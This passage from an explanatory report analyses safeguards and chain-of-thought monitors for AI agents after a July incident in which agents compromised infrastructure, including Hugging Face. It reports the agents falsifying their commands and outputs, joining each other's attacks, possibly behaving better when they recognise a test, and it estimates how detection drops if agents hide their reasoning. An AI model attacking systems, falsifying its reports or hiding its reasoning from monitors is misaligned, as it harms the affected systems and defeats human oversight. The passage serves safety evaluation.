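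A model's output varies from run to run, so repeating one agent's task once proves little. The developer has to compare rates over many runs. Even a very good rate may not be enough when thousands of agents work at once. Suppose that 5% of agents would compromise infrastructure without the safeguards and 0.05% with them. Among 20,000 agents, the expected number falls from 1,000 to 10. The chance that none does so is

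0.9995^20,000 ≈ 0.00005

At least one compromise would therefore almost certainly get past the safeguards. They might still have prevented the July attack, because ten agents may never find one another, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face joined work that others had started. The developer cannot find out whether they would have by testing each agent alone. It would have to run thousands together with a shared package store, inside a sandbox that it trusts more than the last one.

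The original conditions are also hard to restore. OpenAI has removed the package store from that research environment, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack. Unless OpenAI ran the new test before then or made an exception, the hundredfold figure comes from other models. A model may also behave better because it recognises the test, especially if it has learned about the incident. Log replay avoids that problem because the agents' behaviour is already recorded.

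### If models reason less openly

The agents were easier to monitor because they wrote down what they were doing. They tried to falsify their commands and outputs but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a grader with full access could have read it too. METR is unsure why. One possible explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train models on their chains of thought, so the agents may not have learned to expect a grader to read them.

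Suppose a developer later discovered that its training graders had been reading the model's reasoning by mistake. The discovery would not invalidate a successful log replay, because the monitor did find the misconduct in what those agents wrote. But the developer could no longer assume that the next model would write as openly.

How much this matters depends on how well the monitor does without the reasoning. If it catches 95% of misconduct when an agent reasons openly and 40% when it has only the actions to go on, and one agent in ten hides its reasoning, it catches

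0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895

If half of the agents hide their reasoning, the figure falls to 0.675. The developer can measure the 40% today by deleting the reasoning from the July logs and running the monitor again. The share of agents that will hide their reasoning is harder to estimate. It depends on how much of the training the mistake affected and what the model learned from it, and the July logs contain no evidence about either.
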